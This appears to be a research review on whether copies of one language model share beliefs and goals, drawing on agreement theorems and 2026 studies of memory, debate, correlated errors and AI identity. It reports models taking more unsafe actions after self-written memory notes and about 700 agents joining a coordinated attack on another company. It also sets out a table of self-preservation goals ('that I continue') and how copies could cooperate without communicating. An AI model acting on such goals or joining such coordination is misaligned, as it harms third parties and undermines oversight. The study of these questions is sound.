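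If the models' beliefs did change, evidence probably didn't justify all of the change. Reading a political text consistently moved the models' stated positions toward the text's politics. By the law of iterated expectations, an agent about to read a conservative book cannot expect the book to make it more conservative, because it should already have allowed for the arguments such a book is likely to contain. An unusually good book could still change its mind. But if books from both sides regularly move a model toward their authors' views, the model probably hasn't allowed for where the arguments came from. The same applies to debate, because an opponent with an assigned side will argue for it whether or not it is right.

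Geng and colleagues also tested whether relevant facts caused the changes. They deleted the sentences that most resembled each survey question and repeated the test on a smaller set of texts and questions. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, with or without the 200 most similar sentences. With progressive texts, the same deletion lowered its rate from 70% to 53% but raised DeepSeek's from 10% to 28%. This suggests that the general tone of a long text can shift a model's position independently of any particular fact in it. The evidence is weak, though, because the test used only ten questions and a sentence can be relevant to a question without resembling it.

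### Hearsay and the form of the question

One copy may read a log itself while another is only told what it shows. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much this matters using short descriptions of everyday scenes. Each came with a statement about the scene, one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. Jhang presented each of these two sentences either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said".

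When the sentence was presented as something "you learned", the average probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and settings. When the same sentence was presented as hearsay, the average probability moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the recent models tested, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to about 20.

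This discount is consistent with a common prior, because a report of a fact is weaker evidence than the fact. Suppose someone tells a copy whether log 1 points to A or B, and is right three times out of four. The probability of hearing that it points to A is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 if the fault is in A, and 0.35 if it is in B. A copy that hears this should therefore raise its probability that the fault is in A from 0.5 to 0.65, instead of the 0.8 it would reach by reading the log itself. It should go below 0.5 only if it thinks the speaker is wrong more often than right.

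Hearsay still made the models update in the wrong direction more often. The rate rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for the small model OLMo 2. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of updates as well as their size, but noise could produce the same result. If the typical update gets smaller and the answers scatter as much as before, more updates will go in the wrong direction by chance.

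Jhang also changed the format of the answer, which gives a model no information about the scene. Some prompts asked for one probability, and others asked for five probabilities with weights, which Jhang then averaged. The second format reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's movement from 25.3 to 22.8 points and OLMo 2's from 20.0 to 6.3. This difference is inconsistent with a common prior, although it is small in the stronger model. Nobody knows how far each sentence ought to move the probability, so we can't tell from the study which format gives the better answer.

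### Instructions and personas

An instruction can contain evidence. If an engineer tells a copy to check module A first, the engineer may know something about module A. But an instruction can also change how a copy handles evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play the court in historical criminal trials from London and told them which rule to use for updating their beliefs. One of the rules was

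posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. If α is below 1, the agent pays too little attention to its prior, and if β is below 1, it pays too little attention to the evidence.

For example, a copy might start with a probability of 0.2 that module A has a fault, then read a log that points to A. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 0.5. With α = 0.5 it would be 0.67, and with β = 0.5 it would be 0.33. Copies instructed to update in these different ways would disagree even though they had the same prior and read the same log.

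Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such rules approximately, while small ones often struggled. Without a rule, the large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, but the order of the evidence still somewhat affected their verdicts. The study used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models of that period. Newer models have since replaced them all.

Developers assign personas more often than equations, but personas seem to affect probabilities less. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models to judge how likely everyday inferences were. It collected 30 answers per question, with a different demographic or psychological description in the prompt each time. The answers still varied less than people's. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites work in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation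 in models' behavior than the persona did.

Personas can also change choices without changing beliefs. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) proposes comparing two prompts that differ in a single attribute, such as risk tolerance, and measuring the change in the log-odds of the model's answer. Risk tolerance is part of an agent's utility function. If two copies with different risk tolerances choose differently, they may well assign the same probabilities, so a researcher who wants to compare their priors should ask for probabilities as well as choices.

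### Summaries that keep all the evidence

If a summary of a copy's history leaves out evidence, the copy has less information, which is compatible with a common prior. But *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that even a summary that keeps everything relevant can change how a model learns.

An agent watches tosses of a coin of unknown bias, like the one in Aumann's example. If it considers every bias equally likely and has seen k heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. It therefore needs only those two counts from the full record. A copy that has a full list of 64 tosses and a copy that has only the counts should hold the same belief now and revise it in the same way later.

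Li and colleagues selected cases in which a model gave almost the same estimate from the list as from the counts, then added 16 new tosses. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model had started from the counts. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far when the model had started from the list. In the sixth, it moved about the same distance in both cases.

The study expresses the strength of a belief as the equivalent number of new tosses, which should be 64 here. Across nine open models, the list was equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses, and the counts to between 9 and 151. Suppose half of the first 64 tosses are heads, followed by 12 of the next 16. An ideal agent would raise its probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.55. An agent that treated the old evidence as only 9 tosses would move to 0.65, and one that treated it as 151 would move to 0.52. Two copies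 with the same information about the coin could therefore agree at 0.50, read the same new tosses, and then disagree.

Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. Reasoning solved most of the problem. Models that wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67, and they answered from the total even when they had miscounted. Among commercial models from late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

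### What copies remember about users

Many assistants store notes about a user and load them in later conversations, so copies that serve different users start from different contexts. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had saved. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it answers correctly without context.

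For GPT-5.2, an older model, the rate on science and medicine questions was 1.1% when it was given the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with a memory system. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% to between 18% and 41%. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the memory systems save the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, one of these systems, the rate on moral questions was about 42% even when the assistant had objected to the claim, but 7% when the user had accepted the correction.

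The effect is hard to classify. A user's beliefs are evidence, because people are right about many things. When the user's stored belief was correct, memory systems led models to correct their answers to 38% to 43% of the science questions they had got wrong. A copy that has only the user's claim knows less than one that has the whole conversation, so the two can hold different beliefs even with a common prior. But a copy that knows how the memory system works should allow for the possibility that the system dropped a correction.

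Other memories provide no evidence. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemSyco-Bench* that a user's liking for a city does not make it a capital. When they added a single memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. They regard any influence of a user's past beliefs on a factual question as a mistake, which is too strict if the belief is evidence. A Bayesian that weighed such memories correctly would not become less accurate on a representative set of questions, but it could on these, because every memory pointed to a wrong answer.

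*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of unjustified change. In the experiment, users told a model that uncritical feedback had hurt them, for instance because someone had approved a report without checking it, and the model wrote itself a note. It then reviewed sound arguments in a new session. Without notes, five Claude models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of these arguments. With notes, four of the five did so in 46% to 65%. The user's bad experience had no bearing on whether the arguments were sound.

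The notes may have changed the models' threshold for raising a concern and not their beliefs. If a user considers a missed error very serious, a reviewer may reasonably raise a concern when the probability of an error is 20% instead of 50%. All five models also gave lower grades to fully correct solutions of olympiad problems, which a changed threshold explains less well because a grade is supposed to report how good a solution is.

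When users asked a model to stop seeking confirmation during minor cleanup work, the model's own note usually led to more unsafe actions in later, high-stakes tasks than the transcript of the same session did. Raters judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than what the user had said. A note can be false, unlike an agent's information in Aumann's framework, where the true state always lies in the cell the agent has learned. A copy that reads a note can therefore be certain only of its wording, and has to consider how a copy like itself came to write it.

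### Search and other tools

A tool result is usually the part of a copy's context most like a log. Two copies that run different searches have different evidence and may disagree until they share it, even if something irrelevant led them to search for different things. A copy that reads log 1 because a user mentioned it at random can still condition on log 1 correctly.

Selection can mislead someone else who relies on the result. Suppose a copy reads both logs and passes on one that points to A whenever there is one. Someone who thinks the log was chosen at random will raise their probability that the fault is in A from 0.5 to 0.8. But at least one log points to A with probability 0.96 if the fault is in A and 0.36 if it is in B. Someone who knows how the copy selects should therefore raise their probability only to 0.96/1.32, or about 0.73.

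In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) shows that stored memories influence which sources models cite. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using a search tool that gave every copy the same preset results for the same search. When a memory recorded that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. When a memory recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media, the models cited sources of misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 percentage points more often.

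A copy can cite a user's favorite newspaper to suit the user, without this reflecting a belief about the election. But the answer becomes part of the conversation, and if software later compresses that conversation, the cited sources may be all that remains of the search. Copies that received identical results but cited different sources would then have different evidence.

### Fine-tuning

The changes described so far affect only a copy's context. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new text, changes its weights. If a developer fine-tunes one instance on legal documents and another on medical ones, the two are no longer copies in the sense used here, although they still share most of their training.

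*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on first-person reactions and then measured the attitudes that might lie behind them. In all three, the training changed how often the model expected others to treat it badly. It also made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to change an answer after someone objected, but had almost no such effect on Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. Repeating Llama's fine-tuning with other random seeds gave broadly similar results. Models that start from the same weights and train on the same text may therefore stay fairly close, even if chance makes their final weights differ.

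Training text can also contain evidence. A model fine-tuned on the contents of log 1 has, in a sense, read log 1. A common prior could then still describe the model and its unmodified copies, if training changed the model's beliefs as conditioning on the log would have. It is not clear that training does this. To help find out, Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples of a coin's tosses and another directly on the resulting probability, then checking whether the two revise their estimates equally fast when new tosses contradict them.

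Fine-tuned models also resemble Hanson's two astronomers, who have different priors and must ask where those priors came from, more than copies do. The origin of the models' priors is easier to trace, because developers know what text they used for fine-tuning. If a developer chose the text for its style or commercial value, neither model has reason to think its training made it better informed about where the fault lies.

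## Whether copies that communicate come to agree

Ideal Bayesians with a common prior can reach the agreement that Aumann's theorem describes by talking, and Aaronson's bound limits how many messages they need to come close to it. Copies of a model fit the assumptions behind these results only roughly, so we need experiments to find out whether they also reach agreement this way. We also need to know whether an answer is more likely to be right when copies agree on it.

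### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney et al., 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. For each maze, one map showed a random half of the cells and a second map showed the rest. Most models could find at least part of the route when they had both maps. The researchers then gave one map each to two copies of the same model, which had up to 50 messages to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did reliably worse in pairs than alone, even though each pair had the same information as the single model.

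In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first copy gave positions as row and column without explaining this, and the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not reveal the misunderstanding. Aumann's framework rules out such mistakes because it assumes that each agent knows what the other's messages mean.

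Identical weights make two copies likely, but not certain, to favor the same conventions. The odds of a conflict were 40% lower between copies than in mixed pairs. Pairs of weaker models also did much better when a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, wrote only the first message, which defined the coordinates. All these models date from 2025, and stronger models tended to do better in pairs, so the gap may have narrowed since.

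### Exchanging choices or probabilities

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) looked for short messages that would still let agents pool what they know. They compared telling a partner which action seems best with telling it how likely each action is to be right.

A small case of their mathematical model shows the difference. Three fair coins, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each count as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The probability that the answer to some question is yes is

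0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Agent 1 sees the first and third coins, and agent 2 sees the second. Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. The probability is then 0.45, so "no" is the better answer. Agent 1 reports 0.70, because it cannot predict b₂ and the last two terms therefore average to zero. Agent 2 infers that the first coin landed heads and reports 0.55. Agent 1 then infers that the second coin landed tails and reports the correct 0.45.

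If the agents exchange only answers, agent 1 says yes first, and agent 2 also says yes because its probability of 0.55 is above 0.5. Agent 1 learns nothing from this, since agent 2 would have given the same answer at 0.85. The agents agree immediately and stay wrong, which happens for a quarter of all coin tosses. Exchanging probabilities works better here because different evidence always leads to different numbers, unlike in the matching-bits example.

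The numbers that agents report also have to be accurate. Language models often overstate their confidence or lean toward what the previous speaker said. Suppose agent 2 adds some of agent 1's confidence to its own and reports 0.71 instead of 0.55. Agent 1 expects to hear either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.71 is closer to 0.85, so it wrongly concludes that the second coin landed heads and moves to 0.95.

Shi and colleagues then tested both kinds of message on the mazes with four OpenAI models. They report results separately for each model, which suggests that they paired copies of the same model. The agents exchanged four messages before each move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. A route from corner to corner takes at least ten moves, so a pair that got each move right 90% of the time would finish at most about 35% of the mazes.

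Written probabilities worked no better than proposed moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to calibrate the probabilities before passing them on, so that moves with a stated probability of 0.7 would be right 70% of the time. With this correction, the success rate after four messages at least doubled for every model, but it was still far below what the models could achieve with all the information. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

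Part of the improvement had little to do with pooling information. Every route led from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the trained network did about as well as a crude rule that replaced any forecast favoring up or left with equal chances of down and right. The network mostly corrected the copies' general assumptions about mazes, which is closer to fixing a bad prior than to sharing evidence. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule after several messages, so the GPT-5 copies may have learned something from each other's numbers.

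Longer messages did not help copies of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano, which solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's full response. The prompt included an instruction to hurry, which may have lowered all these results.

### Knowing what another copy knows

Agents that exchange probabilities can infer each other's evidence only if each knows how the other reasons and what kind of evidence it might have. Sharing weights does not give copies this knowledge, because a copy cannot tell from its weights who wrote a message or what the writer had read.

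Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, studied whether models use knowledge they share. In one of their games, a storyteller chooses a picture card and gives a clue, and three other players try to identify the card. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of them succeed. The researchers gave two copies of a model the same ten stories and told each copy which player shared them, while the other two players had no stories. For example, one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a picture of a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner recognized the allusion. With shared stories, the strongest models gave 30% to 50% fewer clues that everyone could solve, but they still scored only about half the maximum.

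Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models can infer, without being told, that they share the stories. This test paired Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 rather than with a copy of itself. Both models had a memory of the previous three rounds.

| | Told that they share stories | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: clues that referred to a story | 93% | 20% |
| GPT-5: reasoning that showed awareness of the shared stories | 91% | 10% |
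| Gemini 2.5 Pro: clues that referred to a story | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: reasoning that showed awareness of the shared stories | 96% | 5% |

When the models weren't told that another player had the same stories, neither showed much sign of realizing it. Gemini still used the stories, and its clues scored slightly higher than when it was told. The stories in its context apparently influenced its clues without Gemini inferring anything about its partner.

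Two copies might do better, since a copy could recognize a clue as one it would have given, but the experiment did not test this. It does show that two agents can have the same information without realizing it. They can also share a prior without realizing it because, as Lederman pointed out, having a common prior is different from knowing what it is. If two copies start at 0.5 but neither knows where the other started, neither can tell how much evidence led the other to report 0.8. Developers can supply some of the missing common knowledge by giving all copies the same instructions, including a statement that every copy has received them.

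Gemini's clues also show that agents can coordinate without recognizing what they share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the same attack on another company. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, with the same weights, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. But their joint action does not show that they held the same beliefs, because an agent could have joined to help its peers or to do a task another agent had assigned it.

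### Majorities that do not last

Software that runs several agents on one problem often returns the majority's answer, but agents may change their answers once they read each other's reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a math problem whose correct answer is 13. A system that stopped at this first majority would return 17. After the agents exchange their reasoning, one of the first two notices its mistake and changes its answer to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer.

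Ruan and colleagues measured the effect with three models on grade-school math problems. Accuracy was 85% when they stopped at the first majority and about 98% when they waited until a majority had lasted two rounds. Requiring it to last three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. Two rounds are not always enough, though, since even the ideal Bayesians studied by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can announce the same number twice and then both move to another.

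Their method assumes that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best. They tested this by pairing a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. On a test covering many academic subjects, Llama improved from 43% to 79% after reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer in 100. Copies have no stronger partner to learn from, although one may by chance produce a better argument than the others. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, going from three copies to seven raised accuracy on the grade-school problems only from 88.3% to 90%.

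Debate helps if correct arguments persuade more often than incorrect ones. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyzes a model of debate without this advantage, in which agents treat each other's answers as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. Their average accuracy is then a martingale, so another round of debate does not improve it in expectation.

For example, suppose three copies each have an independent 60% chance of being right. They take turns adopting the answer of a randomly chosen copy until all three agree, which always happens eventually. Each copy's original answer is equally likely to become the shared one, so the shared answer is right 60% of the time. This is less accurate than a majority vote at the start, which would be right 64.8% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

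Real debates include arguments as well as answers, but the arguments don't seem to add much on average. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly, because it turned many right answers wrong as well as correcting many wrong ones. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers drew several chains of reasoning from one model and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy on grade-school math by 17.9 percentage points without any communication. Voting is less suitable when the copies have seen different evidence, since uninformed copies can outvote an informed one, much as they diluted its prediction when Luo and colleagues gave every copy's prediction equal weight.

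### Errors that copies share

A vote among many copies returns whatever answer the model gives most often, so it helps only if that answer is right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much the errors of separate answers overlap when small models make rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. If N answers have errors with correlation r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

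N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth only about 1.10 independent ones. Thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65.

A model's answers to each question varied independently around its own average, so averaging them removes this scatter but not the error that the copies share. Different models also made similar errors, so some of the correlation between the copies' errors probably comes from misleading questions rather than shared weights.

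Other studies found the same problem in groups of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging how sentences relate to each other provided as much evidence as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

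*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

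Agreement is stronger evidence when the copies have read different things, but shared errors still limit its strength. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in module A or module B, and ten copies each read a different log that points to the right module 80% of the time. There is also a 10% chance that the model misunderstands the log format, which would make every copy confuse A with B. Each report is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If all ten copies report A, the probability that the fault is in A rises from 0.5 to only about 0.90, because the model may still have misunderstood the format. Ten independent agents that were each right 74% of the time would raise it above 0.9999. Talking would not help the copies find the mistake, since they would all misread the logs in the same way.

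Communication can also introduce errors of its own. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had 20 agents running on the same model discuss an invented policy question. Software stored each agent's belief as a probability. The model expressed these probabilities in words and converted other agents' words back into numbers, and the software then updated the beliefs by a Bayesian rule that gradually forgets old evidence. When the agents were easy to persuade, they always reached a consensus. Their beliefs started at an average of 0.50, and nobody gave them any evidence about the policy, but they did not always end up near 0.50:

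| Model | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

When Claude and Llama translated opinions between numbers and words, they distorted them mainly in one direction, and the distortion built up over 400 messages. Even a slight distortion can have a large effect when agents are easily persuaded, because they keep little of their original beliefs. With this experiment's settings, if every message came across one percentage point too low, the consensus would eventually settle about 33 points too low.

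## Whether copies share goals and count as one agent

Copies that agree about every fact can still work against each other if their goals differ. The theorems about group choice assume a list of members, each with its own probabilities and utility function. It is clear whom to list when the members are people, but with copies of a model, a member could be one conversation, one character or the whole set of copies. The choice affects whether the members' goals conflict.

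### Who could hold the beliefs and goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies work with several other AI systems, and one of the agents involved uses a defense contractor's network without permission. To hold the right AI responsible, a court would have to decide whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or 18.

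Beliefs and goals could belong to at least five things: the weights, a single copy, the persona (the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant), the system that combines a model with tools and stored memories, or the collection of copies running at once.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a thread, meaning a conversation together with its accumulated memory. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives reasons to prefer the thread to the model or the hardware. A model in the abstract does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to describe it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between servers in different states and one chip handles many conversations. A thread persists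 when the conversation moves between servers, and even when the service switches to another model halfway.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough, and that instances meet this condition but models do not. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their account, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue. Two copies would then share the part of their utility function that comes from training and could differ in the rest.

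When a service switches models, Beckmann and Butlin think that the new model brings a new mind, while Chalmers sees one continuing agent. Beckmann and Butlin base this on the intermediate results that a model stores as it processes each token and uses for later tokens. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word. If another model took over partway through the line, it would have to reread the text and form its own plan, and it might end the line with "habit". Another server with the same weights would rebuild almost the same internal state, including the plan. Both views treat two separate conversations as two members of a group, even if the weights are the same.

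Agents can also be counted by persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users interact with something like a character in a story. Beckmann and Butlin consider the view that a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, wherever they run. On that view, all copies with the same persona would be one mind.

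Such a mind could believe contradictory things at once, for example if one user told copy 1 about a recent event and another told copy 2 something that rules it out. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. We could also say that the persona holds the prior and each copy holds its own posterior. If the copies also had the same utility function, they would form a team in Marschak and Radner's sense.

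### Same weights, different goals

A model's preferences seem to depend on its persona. A study by Beckmann, Butlin and two colleagues found a signal in a model's internal activity that tracks its preference for a task. With the usual assistant persona, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an "evil" persona, the signal becomes strong for phishing. The evidence on beliefs is less consistent. One study they cite found that a model's internal marker of truth changes with its persona, but another found that such markers stay largely intact when a model plays a historical figure.

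In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that had gradually led the open model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They kept the text and weights the same but shifted the stored results from the model's earlier replies back toward the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with and without this change. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a "language model" every time with it. Identical weights and text therefore do not guarantee the same persona, although copies would not normally differ in this way unless someone tampered with them.

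Developers can also deliberately train copies to have conflicting goals. Suppose a developer trains a model to debate itself and rewards each side for winning. Both sides have the same weights, but one tries to convince a judge that a fault is in module A, and the other that it is in module B. If the developer instead has two copies solve different parts of a problem and rewards both only when the whole solution is right, training encourages them to pursue the same result.

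### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

A copy may want someone to repair the fault, or it may want to finish the repair itself. Copies that care only about whether the fault gets repaired have the same utility function, because that is a fact about the world. But if each copy's goal is "that I finish my task", the word "I" refers to a different copy in each case, as it did in Gilboa's two programs that both contained "I am smarter". Copy 1's utility is 1 if copy 1 finishes, and copy 2's is 1 if copy 2 finishes. If there is only enough computing time for one of them, their goals conflict even though both state them in the same words.

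Combined with different beliefs, such goals bring back the impossibility result. Suppose copy 1 gives a fault in A a probability of 0.8 and copy 2 gives it 0.2. In each row of this table, the group compares two plans, and the copy not named never finishes:

| | Plan that depends on the fault | Plan that depends on a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Finishes if the fault is in A | Finishes with probability 0.8 |
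| Copy 2 | Finishes if the fault is in A | Finishes with probability 0.2 |

Copy 1 is indifferent between the plans in the first row. So is copy 2, because it doesn't finish under either of them. The version of the Pareto condition that Harsanyi used then requires the group to be indifferent too. If the group attaches any value to copy 1 finishing, it must give A a probability of 0.8. By the same argument, if it attaches any value to copy 2 finishing, it must give A a probability of 0.2 in the second row. A single expected-utility maximizer can't have both probabilities, so it has to ignore one copy's goal entirely.

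Now suppose both copies care only about whether someone repairs the fault. One plan is to patch A, which works only if the fault is in A. The other plan works with probability q wherever the fault is. Copy 1 prefers to patch A if q is below 0.8, and copy 2 prefers to patch A if q is below 0.2, so they agree only when q is below 0.2 or above 0.8. A group that assigns a probability of 0.5 that the fault is in A respects their shared preference in both cases, which illustrates Mongin's exception for identical utilities.

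A group whose members have self-regarding goals can still act as one agent if they have the same probabilities, since the group can then add up their utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem. But such goals make it harder to reach the same probabilities, because ideal Bayesians come to agree by exchanging reports that they can assume are honest. If a coordinator will let copy 1 finish only when the fault seems to be in A, copy 1 gains by reporting that its log points to A whatever the log shows. Copy 2 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the report. Copies that only want the fault repaired have no such reason to mislead each other. Even honest copies with the same evidence can differ in their probabilities, because of the scatter that Smolin and Wilder measured.

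### What "I" refers to

Self-regarding goals divide copies only if each copy counts just itself as "I". Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Self*, describe six ways to draw this boundary: the five candidates above, and the lineage of successive models from one developer. They argue that an AI's efforts to preserve itself will depend on which boundary it adopts. We can extend their argument to two copies of one model that both have the goal "that I continue":

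| What "I" refers to | What the goal requires | Whether the two copies compete |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nobody deletes or changes the weights | No |
| The single copy | This conversation goes on | Yes, if only one can go on |
| The persona | Later models learn the same character | No, if they have the same persona |
| The system with its memory | Its notes, prompts and tools survive | Possibly, if they belong to different systems |
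| The lineage | New models carry on the line | No |
| The collection of copies | Enough copies keep running | No, even if one of them has to stop |

According to Douglas and colleagues, telling a model to draw the boundary of its self differently can change its behavior as much as giving it a different goal. This makes sense for self-regarding goals, because changing what "I" refers to changes the utility function. A developer might therefore be able to switch copies between competing and cooperating by rewriting a few sentences of their instructions.

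Douglas and colleagues also tested which identities models prefer. In each trial, the instructions gave the model one identity, and the model rated how much it would like to switch to each of seven identities on a five-point scale. One of the seven described the model as its weights but contained contradictions, and models consistently gave it low ratings. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a coherent identity makes it easier for a model to predict the text it is supposed to produce. They also found that different models tend to prefer different identities.

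A follow-up blog post, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, repeated the test with five models and contradictory versions of six identities. On average, the models again preferred each coherent identity to its contradictory version. But when their instructions gave them a contradictory identity, their average rating for it was higher than for any alternative in 36 of 48 cases. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 each preferred the identity they already had in all 48, while GPT-5.2 and two Claude Opus models did so less often. Two copies with the same weights but different instructions may therefore each endorse their own identity. Newer models may be less attached to an assigned identity, and a model may not act on an identity it rates highly.

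Asking a copy whether it sees other copies as part of itself may not settle the matter. In another experiment by Douglas and colleagues, a model described its own nature differently depending on the assumptions of whoever was talking to it, even when the conversation was about something else.

### How well copies might coordinate

Douglas and colleagues give four reasons to expect AI instances to coordinate unusually well. They can communicate faster than people and might one day exchange internal states directly. Instances of one model probably have more similar preferences than the members of a human group. When one instance finds a good way to cooperate, others can copy it immediately. They can check on each other with the tools that humans are developing to oversee AI. Only the similar preferences suggest that copies share one utility function. The other three would also help agents with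 different goals make and keep agreements.

Copies might cooperate without communicating or sharing a goal. Suppose each of two copies can give up 1 unit of utility to give the other 3, and each cares only about its own utility. Whatever the other copy does, each does better by not helping. But a copy may expect another run of the same weights to make the same choice it does, with some probability r. Its expected utility is then 3r − 1 if it helps and 3(1 − r) if it doesn't, so it should help if r is above 2/3. If both help, each ends up with 2 units, as they would if both were trying to maximize their total.

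Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because they judge an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, while causal decision theorists reject it because one copy's helping does not cause the other to help. Even an agent that accepts the argument has less reason to help as the copies' contexts diverge and their choices become harder to predict from each other.

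A commenter on Douglas and colleagues' post about the paper objects that coordination is easy mainly for agents set up to work on the same task. A shopping agent and the sales bots it bargains with have little reason to show each other their internal states, even if they all have the same weights, because each works for a different owner.

Arbel and colleagues also doubt that a model, an instance or a thread reliably corresponds to one set of goals. A cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture. They propose companies that AIs would run and humans would own, each with a digital certificate controlling its money and computing power. An AI in charge of such a company would have good reason to test new copies before giving them access, because a copy with different goals could spend the company's assets pursuing those goals. Arbel and colleagues expect companies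 that neglect this testing to fail, so that the surviving companies pursue coherent goals. Each surviving company would then behave like one agent, whether or not its AIs had the same weights.

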